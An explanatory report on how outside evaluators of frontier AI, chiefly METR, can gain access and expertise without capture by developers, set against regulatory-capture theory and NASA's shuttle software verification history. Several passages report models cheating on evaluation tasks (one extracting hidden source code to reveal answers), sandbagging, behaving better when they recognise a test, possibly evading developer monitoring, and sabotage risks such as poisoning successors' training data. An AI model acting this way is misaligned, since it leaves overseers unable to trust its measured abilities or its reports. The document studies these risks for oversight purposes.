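# How evaluators of frontier AI can gain expertise without being captured by developers

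## Why is it hard for an evaluator to be both expert and independent?

Frontier AI evaluation is the testing and inspection of the most capable general-purpose AI systems by people outside the teams that build them. Non-profit groups, private firms and government institutes do this work, and their findings help governments, customers and the public decide how much to trust a new system. Evaluators need skilled staff, computing power and information, most of which are inside the companies they assess. An evaluator that gets these resources from a developer comes to depend on that developer, but without them it may miss problems because it cannot examine the system closely enough.

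METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a typical case. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, had access to the model for ten business days before release and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). It used an API, which let it send requests to the model while the model stayed on computers Anthropic controlled. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

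In its *System Card* (2026), the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its research scientists and cites external testing as consistent with that finding. But METR said that in its part of the testing, it had not tried to verify that the model stayed within any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its makers intend).

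### Testing a model and auditing a company

To evaluate a model, testers give it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or carrying out a small research project, and infer from the results what a user could achieve with it in the world. An audit also covers the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor would ask how the company protects a model from theft, what it uses the model for internally, and who can stop a release.

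Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation because a model can do damage inside a company that never releases it, and because a good test result for one component is weak evidence about the whole. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company tells them and can mainly assess one system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches level one, and nobody yet has the technical means for levels three and four.

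METR carried out two assessments at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with different levels of access. For its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had API access and some information from the company. For its broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal material, and in exchange Anthropic could redact the report. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers got a better-informed judgment that they were less able to check.

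### What competence consists of

A competent evaluator can find a serious fault that the developer missed or did not report. That takes people, tools, inside information and practice on real systems.

The people who best understand how a frontier model fails are usually those who trained it or its predecessor. Anyone else has to learn the system first. Software engineers had this problem long before AI. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) notes that a checking team inside the developer's company has more staff who already know the system, so it learns faster and costs less. An AI auditor also needs skills beyond machine learning. Brundage and colleagues list evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations form consortia when no single one has all the skills.

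Tests of frontier models quickly become too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one without building more and harder tasks. Running such tests also takes a lot of computing power. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models.

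Later that month METR (2026) had worse trouble measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts. METR treated none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

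Inside information can displace testing as the main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It used its own tests to supplement this evidence. METR also warned in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that future models might learn to misbehave without setting off their developer's monitoring. A traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened, according to METR, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

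Outside evaluators can work with an unreleased model only when its developer lets them, so their practice depends on the developer's schedule. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the published access periods. The list is a rough guide, because an AI model did much of the compiling, with human spot-checks, and many companies disclose no duration. The periods range from three working days, for the British government's testers on Claude Opus 4.6, to several weeks for some other models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, twice what METR had for Opus 5.5. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Evaluators can practise on released models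 without anyone's permission, as METR has done with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but by then the developer has already decided to release them.

### How capture works

The worry about all this borrowing has a long literature, mostly about government regulators. The economist George Stigler gave it its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. He thought firms want the state's power to coerce, above all to keep out new competitors. His evidence included the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railways mostly on short journeys, and the limits were tighter in states where the average rail haul was short. The length of rail hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted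 for about half the variation in limits on four-wheeled trucks.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, though the idea has carried his name ever since. His method has drawn heavy criticism. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that he inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Almost any rule moves money around, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. They reserve the word capture for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

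- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Few accusations meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the arrangement. They also distinguish the kind of capture Stigler described, in which incumbents use rules to shut out rivals, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the closer parallel for a safety evaluator, whose most likely failure is being too lenient.

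Evaluators are captured when their judgment is lastingly biased toward the interests of those they assess. This definition is broader than Carpenter and Moss's because such a bias can develop without anyone at the developer planning it. Anyone who accuses a particular company of causing the bias still needs the proof that Carpenter and Moss require.

Money is the most obvious route to capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was partly funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, seems to have courted them with the promise of lax regulation. Careers are a less visible route, because an official who hopes for a better-paid job in the industry has a reason to avoid making enemies there. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and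 mid-2010. He does not take this as a sign of corruption, but it means that the regulators and the industry's representatives are largely the same people at different stages of their careers.

Control of information is a third route, and it can work by supplying too much information or too little. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on companies that overwhelm an agency with complex submissions, all of which it must legally consider. AI evaluators more often get too little. Where no law compels access, a developer chooses what to show and can choose differently next time. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public material.

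Regulators can also lose independence by coming to share the industry's outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that they lean toward the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one set of supporting experiments, participants sorted into groups at random or by a trivial trait gave more money to members of their own group. In another study, players received better offers after experimenters labelled them "stars", supposedly for their performance on a trivia quiz that had almost no bearing on who got the label. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. When an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the visitors, the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." None of the experiments took place in a regulator's office,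 and Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome.

Identification can also work against capture. People who join an environmental regulator tend to already have strong views about protecting the environment, and Kwak suggests that this helps explain why observers often cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as a regulator that industry has not captured.

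An evaluator can also depend on a developer without being captured by it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about the risks of AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. By then METR was a regular partner of Anthropic and relied on it for access. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. One critical review cannot rule out softer judgments elsewhere, but it is evidence against the idea that an evaluator who needs a developer's help must end up agreeing with it.

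### The cost of distance, and a test of independence

Keeping evaluators well away from developers avoids the dangers of closeness but can make their checks less effective. The US Air Force described this problem to a National Research Council committee. It used independent verification and validation (IV&V) teams, outsiders who check that software matches its specification and does what its users need. These teams found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and their presence made developers more careful. But the further a team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived. A distant evaluator may also miss a fault altogether. The committee thought the kind of cursory check that programmes fall back on when money is short gave little assurance against errors built into the design or failures in unusual conditions.

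The committee's answer was to stop treating independence as a single quantity and to ask about it in three parts.

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They should use their own tools, or run extra tests on shared ones in case a flaw in a tool hides the same error from both them and the developer. *Managerial independence* means that the checkers, not the developer, decide what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to raise. *Financial independence* means that someone outside the development programme controls the checkers' budget, so that the developer cannot cut funding for an unwelcome inquiry.

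None of the three kinds of independence rules out close contact with developers. In the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote software and another checked it. The committee classed this arrangement as independent on all three counts, and observed that checkers of this kind typically keep a close working relationship with developers. Partial independence is common, though. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme, but the programme funded part of its checking.

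METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol roughly passes two parts and fails the third. METR used its own staff and tasks and took no fee, although OpenAI supplied the access. The evaluation fails on control over publication, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report and the company had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says there was an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It also told readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

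NASA, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have dealt with the same problem for decades, each in a different way. NASA uses outside teams to check software, nuclear regulators employ experts directly, and aviation authorities rely on engineers who certify aircraft for the government while the manufacturer pays their salaries. We can judge these arrangements by their results, because evaluators caught some serious faults and missed others, including the one behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

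## Who evaluates frontier AI today, and what do they need from developers?

Few organisations outside the developers can examine a frontier model in depth. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, working alongside government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR measures time horizons and reviews developers' written arguments about risk. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. SecureBio studies the risk of biological weapons, and its Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems in handling viruses. Irregular tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for inspecting how AI systems behave.

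It is unclear how many people do this work. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund regular public reports on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing, which suggests that nobody had good figures. Teams on individual jobs can be very small. METR, for example, has six people working inside Anthropic.

Newer entrants come from other lines of business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and that in October 2026 it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The consortium MLCommons (2026) has announced a programme in which developers can practise on its private benchmarks while they tune a model, then take an official test for a verified result. MLCommons would be both helping developers prepare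 for the test and marking it. Brundage and colleagues think audit firms should strictly separate assurance from other services, such as consulting.

Some of the money comes from developers. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts free model use but no fees for its risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. An evaluator that will not charge the developer must raise that money elsewhere, for example from philanthropy. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has called for more work on testing AI capabilities and has warned that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access.

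Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which makes it harder to call the team operationally independent. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Such social ties are one of the routes to cultural capture that Kwak described. They are a reason to scrutinise METR's findings, but they do not show that METR has softened any.

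### What each kind of access reveals

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends requests to a model and studies the answers. This shows only how the model behaves under the conditions the evaluator tested, so the worst behaviour observed is a lower limit on the harm the model could do.

*Gray-box* access also lets an evaluator see part of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). This helps the evaluator catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because it can look like a real inability when only the answer is visible. OpenAI has given several organisations direct access to chains of thought for this reason.

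*White-box* access covers the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and all the activity inside it as it runs. An evaluator can then study how the model produces a behaviour, and may find tendencies that do not show up in its answers to ordinary questions.

*Outside-the-box* access is a separate category that covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which answer any request, even a harmful one. A helpful-only version shows what a user could get if the safeguards failed. Evaluators can also find faults through documents and correspondence that prompting would not reveal. While preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR learned that Anthropic's automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that reward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of the tasks.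 Anthropic had checked those by hand. Anthropic also told METR that a set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the others.

Most evaluators see much less. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that the majority had only public access. White-box access was highly limited, and developers that revealed chains of thought sometimes shared only a few static examples. Companies often declined to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, and such training could spoil the test for later models. Even ordinary API access was unreliable because developers imposed very low request limits, updated models during tests, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded.

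Sometimes evaluators lack the equipment to run a test themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could make it dangerous in biology or hacking by training it further. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The assessors could find weaknesses in the design, but they had not repeated the experiment, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened.

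METR's access grew sharply during 2026. When it investigated an incident that summer involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, it received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But METR examined only events from 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week, and did not cover earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or OpenAI's own investigation.

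In October Anthropic gave METR's six-person team what it calls employee-like access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### One review from start to finish

METR published the dates and terms of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, so we can follow the work step by step. Anthropic argued in the report that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for instance by planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

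METR had already reviewed a pilot report of the same kind in 2025, and Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for that review. A mutual non-disclosure agreement covered the new review.

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft, marking five passages it proposed to withhold from the public. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document, and asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its internal critics, the Alignment Stress-Testing team.

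METR drew on test results it had collected for other purposes. While measuring the time horizon of Opus 4.6, it had found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for the previous version. It had not checked the two models in quite the same way, but it cited the cheating as one reason to doubt that Anthropic's training had worked as well as the company believed.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report in response and returned it on 3 March. The next day METR submitted two reviews for clearance, one of the original report and one of the revision. It published both on 12 March and advised readers to use the review of the original (METR, 2026). The review of the revision had two fewer significant objections and six fewer minor ones. It is good that a developer fixes faults after seeing a draft, but if METR had published only the second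 review, readers would not have known how much there was to fix.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but thought the argument had weak points. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic had not examined this closely enough. The main evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR had that evidence only because its review came after the release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

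Under the terms, Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove sensitive information from it, and METR could tell readers about any removals. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor point that would have revealed too much about how training had changed between the two versions of the model, and said none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

The same terms applied to METR's May review, which criticised Anthropic's staff survey, and Anthropic requested no redactions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had written that none of the 16 surveyed employees believed the model met a certain threshold. Five had at first given answers that pointed to higher risk, and Anthropic had followed up with them. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so Anthropic had counted a missing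 answer as a no. METR learned this through private correspondence.

The terms had improved by autumn. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact, but METR may say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Under these terms, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

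### Where developers have leverage

All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern Anthropic, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR's later review covered only one section. Other developers also treat outside assessment as optional. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are frontier developers, describes it as a complement to the work of internal teams, for use "where appropriate".

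Contracts give developers more detailed control. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and one lets a tester use its work for non-commercial research only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. Confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A looser excerpt allows non-commercial publication of results from a publicly released version of the model, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, although trade secrets stay protected for longer. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause in the stricter excerpt does not limit it to those grounds.

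Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically negotiate such contracts one at a time and in secret, so an evaluator may not know that a rival got better terms. Short testing windows weaken its position further, because arguing about a clause leaves less time for testing.

Developers' contracts permit them to do more than they are known to have done. Anthropic had one minor point reworded in March, and in November it redacted most of METR's best evidence on the pace of AI research at the company. METR disclosed both actions and did not report that either changed its judgment.

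The veto is harder to assess because outsiders see little evidence of an unpublished review. In the spring, though, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was under way. If Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders could have noticed that the review never appeared. An evaluator may lack this protection if its contract makes even the terms of the work confidential.

We can only infer that evaluators want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the findings, the auditor may believe that future work or access does. This belief could lead an evaluator to soften its wording or drop an objection it is unsure of, even if the developer says nothing. METR has kept criticising Anthropic in public, but we can learn little from this about evaluators that publish less.

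### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
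| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; gray-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
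| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They classed METR's 2025 pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. The depth of METR's access in its autumn work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2.

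The independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, auditors need several sources of revenue and must observe cooling-off periods when staff move between companies and auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. The light requirements at AAL-1 keep a basic audit affordable, but that is also the level where the auditor depends most on the company's word. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the proposal's many co-authors. They know the practical difficulties well, and their organisations could gain work if auditing spread.

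### What the AEF-1 standard changes

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has tried to set minimum terms for their work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's 2025 standard, AEF-1, covers model access, pay that depends on results, and recusal (stepping aside because of a conflict of interest). Brundage and colleagues, who draw heavily on AEF-1, add that evaluators should choose their own metrics and methods, so that they do more than confirm the tests a company has already selected.

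AEF-1 therefore removes some forms of dependence on developers. A developer cannot offer a bonus for a clean result or limit the evaluator to tests the developer expects the model to pass. Anyone with a serious conflict of interest is recused from the evaluation.

Other forms of dependence remain, but the evaluator has to disclose them. Brundage and colleagues include financial dependence among the conflicts an evaluator must declare under AEF-1. They also list what to check when judging whether an assessment meets the standard: the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. OpenAI's payment policy would pass, since the company says no fee depends on the result. Its right to approve publications looks like a constraint to disclose. Disclosing it helps somewhat, because readers who know that a developer could have blocked a report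 can treat the report's reassurances with more caution.

Developers are also writing guidance on evaluation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests, and OpenAI hopes it will inform emerging standards. Developers' advice is useful because they know a lot about how tests fail, but it also gives them influence over how others judge them.

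AEF-1 cannot force a developer to invite outside evaluators. Evaluators wrote it and can refuse work that falls short of it. But a developer can then choose a less strict evaluator or, where no law requires an outside assessment, go without one. An evaluator could also meet all of AEF-1's conditions and still lose access after a critical report.

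## How did NASA build independent software checking, and did it work?

NASA's independent software checks grew out of the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years and asked outside experts to review how it found and handled all kinds of dangers. Software did not cause the accident, but the review covered software faults too.

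Computers controlled almost every phase of a shuttle flight. Four of the five on-board computers ran the main software simultaneously and the fifth ran a backup, according to the General Accounting Office (1991), the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some events had to happen within milliseconds of the planned time, or the crew could die. Engineers also changed thousands of lines of code for each flight, so a good record on past flights was weak evidence that the next version would work.

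In January 1988 a National Research Council panel reported that the shuttle's software process was well run but doubted that the checks were independent. One IBM group wrote the main software and another checked it under the same contract, and the managers of both groups reported to the same supervisor. The panel wanted people outside the shuttle programme to take responsibility for approving the software. In March the House science committee urged NASA "in the strongest possible terms" to set up independent checks.

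Although NASA believed its procedures were adequate, it expanded a contract with Intermetrics, a firm that had played no part in developing the software, at a cost of about $4 million a year. Officials let Intermetrics choose its own methods. NASA also appointed a 16-member steering group, which met once, in June 1988. Some members wanted an independent oversight office that would report to NASA's headquarters safety office and be funded outside the shuttle programme's budget. Then the chairman moved to the space station programme, and the group never submitted a formal recommendation.

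By 1990 the shuttle office planned to end Intermetrics' checks the following year. Shuttle officials said that NASA already produced reliable software and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### What 6 out of 219 can show

In February 1991 the General Accounting Office reported that the shuttle office had implemented 6 of Intermetrics' 219 recommendations. Another 51 were awaiting analysis or review. The office had put off 29 as minor points of documentation or maintenance and ruled that the other 133 were invalid or required no change to the software. Officials said the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or ones that NASA's own checks would have caught. In its formal reply, NASA wrote that it had adopted every recommendation critical to flight.

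The rate of under 3% is a poor measure of what the $4 million a year bought. It reflects what the customer decided to do, and the customer was the office that wanted to stop paying. It also counts a correction to a document the same as a fault that could destroy the shuttle, though one serious fault among the six might have justified the whole contract.

The best evidence for the shuttle office's view is that Intermetrics did not dispute any of the office's decisions, although it could have appealed to NASA headquarters. The director of the firm's avionics division said the firm had agreed with NASA in every case. However, the shuttle programme also paid Intermetrics for systems engineering, which officials liked and planned to continue. This gave the firm a reason not to appeal, but the auditors reported no sign that it had held back.

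The auditors defended independent checking on other grounds. They argued that its purpose is to add assurance, so "at its best, it should not discover any significant software errors." This argument has some merit, but it makes the value of the checks almost impossible to disprove, because finding faults would show that the checkers are useful and finding none would show that the software is sound. A more informative test is whether the checkers found serious faults that the developers had missed.

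### Faults that the developers missed

NASA asked the National Research Council for another review. A committee chaired by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson began work in January 1992, when the shuttle office was planning to end independent verification and validation (IV&V) by October. NASA told the committee to judge whether the shuttle needed IV&V, not how well Intermetrics had performed.

The National Research Council committee's interim report, *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992), counted 37 error reports that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted. Twelve concerned Severity 1 errors, which could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. The checkers had found several Severity 1 errors that the developers' process had missed. One could have shut down all the main engines. Three others could have caused the loss of the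 shuttle and crew if the astronauts had needed the backup software while aborting a launch.

All four faults involved how the main and backup software worked together. IBM had written the main software and Rockwell the backup. Each company had an incentive to concentrate on its own part, while Intermetrics' job was to look at both.

The severity scale does not account for how likely a failure is, so we cannot conclude that Intermetrics prevented 12 accidents. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that NASA would have caught everything important anyway. By 1992 the shuttle office itself acknowledged that the checks had been valuable and effective, though it now argued that the software was mature enough to do without them.

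The National Research Council disagreed. IV&V cost $3.2 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and checking the shuttle's flight software, while a replacement shuttle had cost about $2 billion. The committee thought nobody could accurately measure the risk of a software accident, but it judged the other proposed uses of the money less important. It also warned that the risk could increase as the software aged, because engineers kept changing the code while its original programmers moved on.

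The danger had become clear that May, when Endeavour's crew was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite and the software that calculated the shuttle's approach failed to produce an answer. It was comparing very precise figures for the shuttle's position and speed with less precise limits. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before sending up a usable value from the ground. A recent software update had introduced the error. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and examined other parts only occasionally, once the shuttle programme had identified a pressing issue.

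The 24 Intermetrics staff still on the job, down from 40, had worked on shuttle systems for an average of 6.7 years. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the software. The team had also built or bought tools for comparing versions of the code and tracing how its parts depended on each other. NASA's safety offices had neither the people nor the tools to take over the work. One office proposed to check only whether developers followed their procedures, without examining the software. The committee advised NASA not to move the work unless it kept the Intermetrics team until the replacement team had comparable skills.

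The National Research Council concluded in its final report of 1993 that the checkers had good technical independence but little control over their work or budget. The shuttle office funded and directed them, and the shuttle's software control board decided which functions they could investigate. The council regarded this as a compromise between independence and close teamwork. It thought that the arrangement was effective, but that checkers outside the shuttle programme would do better.

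NASA agreed to make IV&V a permanent part of the shuttle programme, in its existing form. Its headquarters safety office was unable to take charge. According to the National Research Council, the office did not routinely receive reports of software problems. Some of its staff said they were grateful to be invited to the committee's meetings because they could learn what was happening in the shuttle software programme.

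### A home in West Virginia

While the shuttle office was trying to save $3.2 million a year, Congress ordered NASA to spend $10 million on a building for independent verification and validation (IV&V). A 1991 law directed the money to West Virginia University, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). NASA awarded the grant in January 1992, signed the first operating contract in July 1993, and had a finished building in Fairmont, West Virginia, in May 1994.

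Under the grant, the university's research corporation would own the building and pay to run it. In June 1993, with construction under way, a university official wrote to Senator Robert Byrd and Representative Alan Mollohan asking for help getting NASA to pay the running costs instead. NASA agreed the next month. The Inspector General could not establish whether either politician had intervened, but found that NASA had no legal obligation to pay.

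According to a training presentation by NASA (2014), the headquarters safety office controlled the IV&V programme from 1991. Control passed in 1996 to the Ames Research Center, which emphasised research, and in 2000 to the Goddard Space Flight Center, which emphasised practical work. The space station programme began using IV&V in 1994, and in 1999 NASA's senior managers extended the IV&V mandate to all the agency's software.

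In 2003 NASA returned responsibility for the programme's work to the headquarters safety office. It also moved the funding to the agency's general overhead budget, so the checkers' basic funding no longer depended on the projects they were checking. Reviewers had been asking for this kind of separation since 1988.

### How the programme works

NASA chooses which software to check by risk. According to a 2014 report by the NASA Office of Inspector General, the chief engineer's office asks every NASA location each year what software it is developing. It then selects the projects that are most likely to fail and would do the most harm if they did. A Board of Advisors, chaired by the chief of safety, recommends which of these projects should get funding for checks. NASA's mission directorates, which run the projects, also have seats on the board, so they influence which projects get checked.

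For each project, the IV&V programme writes a plan for who will check the software, how they will evaluate it and how they will report their findings. The checkers can start before any code exists by analysing the requirements, and they then analyse the design, the code and the developer's test plans. At each stage they ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond properly when something goes wrong.

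Reading code can expose faults before they cause trouble in flight. For example, when NASA gave the shuttle new computers, programmers used parts of memory addresses that the processor reserved for its own instructions, which could have made the program jump to an unknown location. The IV&V contractors wrote five reports about the problem, and NASA resolved it by changing documentation and the tool that translated the code for the computers.

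Since 2011 the programme has also had its own test laboratory, JSTAR, so it does not have to rely entirely on the developer's tests.

A finding needs to reach someone who can act on it. In the shuttle program, the checkers routinely talked to developers and took part in the software control board, which made the final decision on changes. They could appeal to headquarters if they disagreed. By 2014, the director of the IV&V facility answered to the agency's chief of safety, so the checkers could take an objection past a project manager worried about a launch date.

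### What the audits found

An agency-level budget did not ensure that the checkers saw all the important software. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003) found that nobody had given the Fairmont facility a complete list of NASA's software projects. Its staff had been phoning colleagues and searching NASA websites to find out which projects existed.

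A $72 million laboratory for experiments on the space station had not been assessed for whether it needed independent verification and validation (IV&V). After the auditors raised this, its managers concluded that it did. The auditors also found that NASA's contract with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds many of its planetary spacecraft, did not require JPL to follow the IV&V policy. NASA added the requirement to the next contract, which took effect in October 2003.

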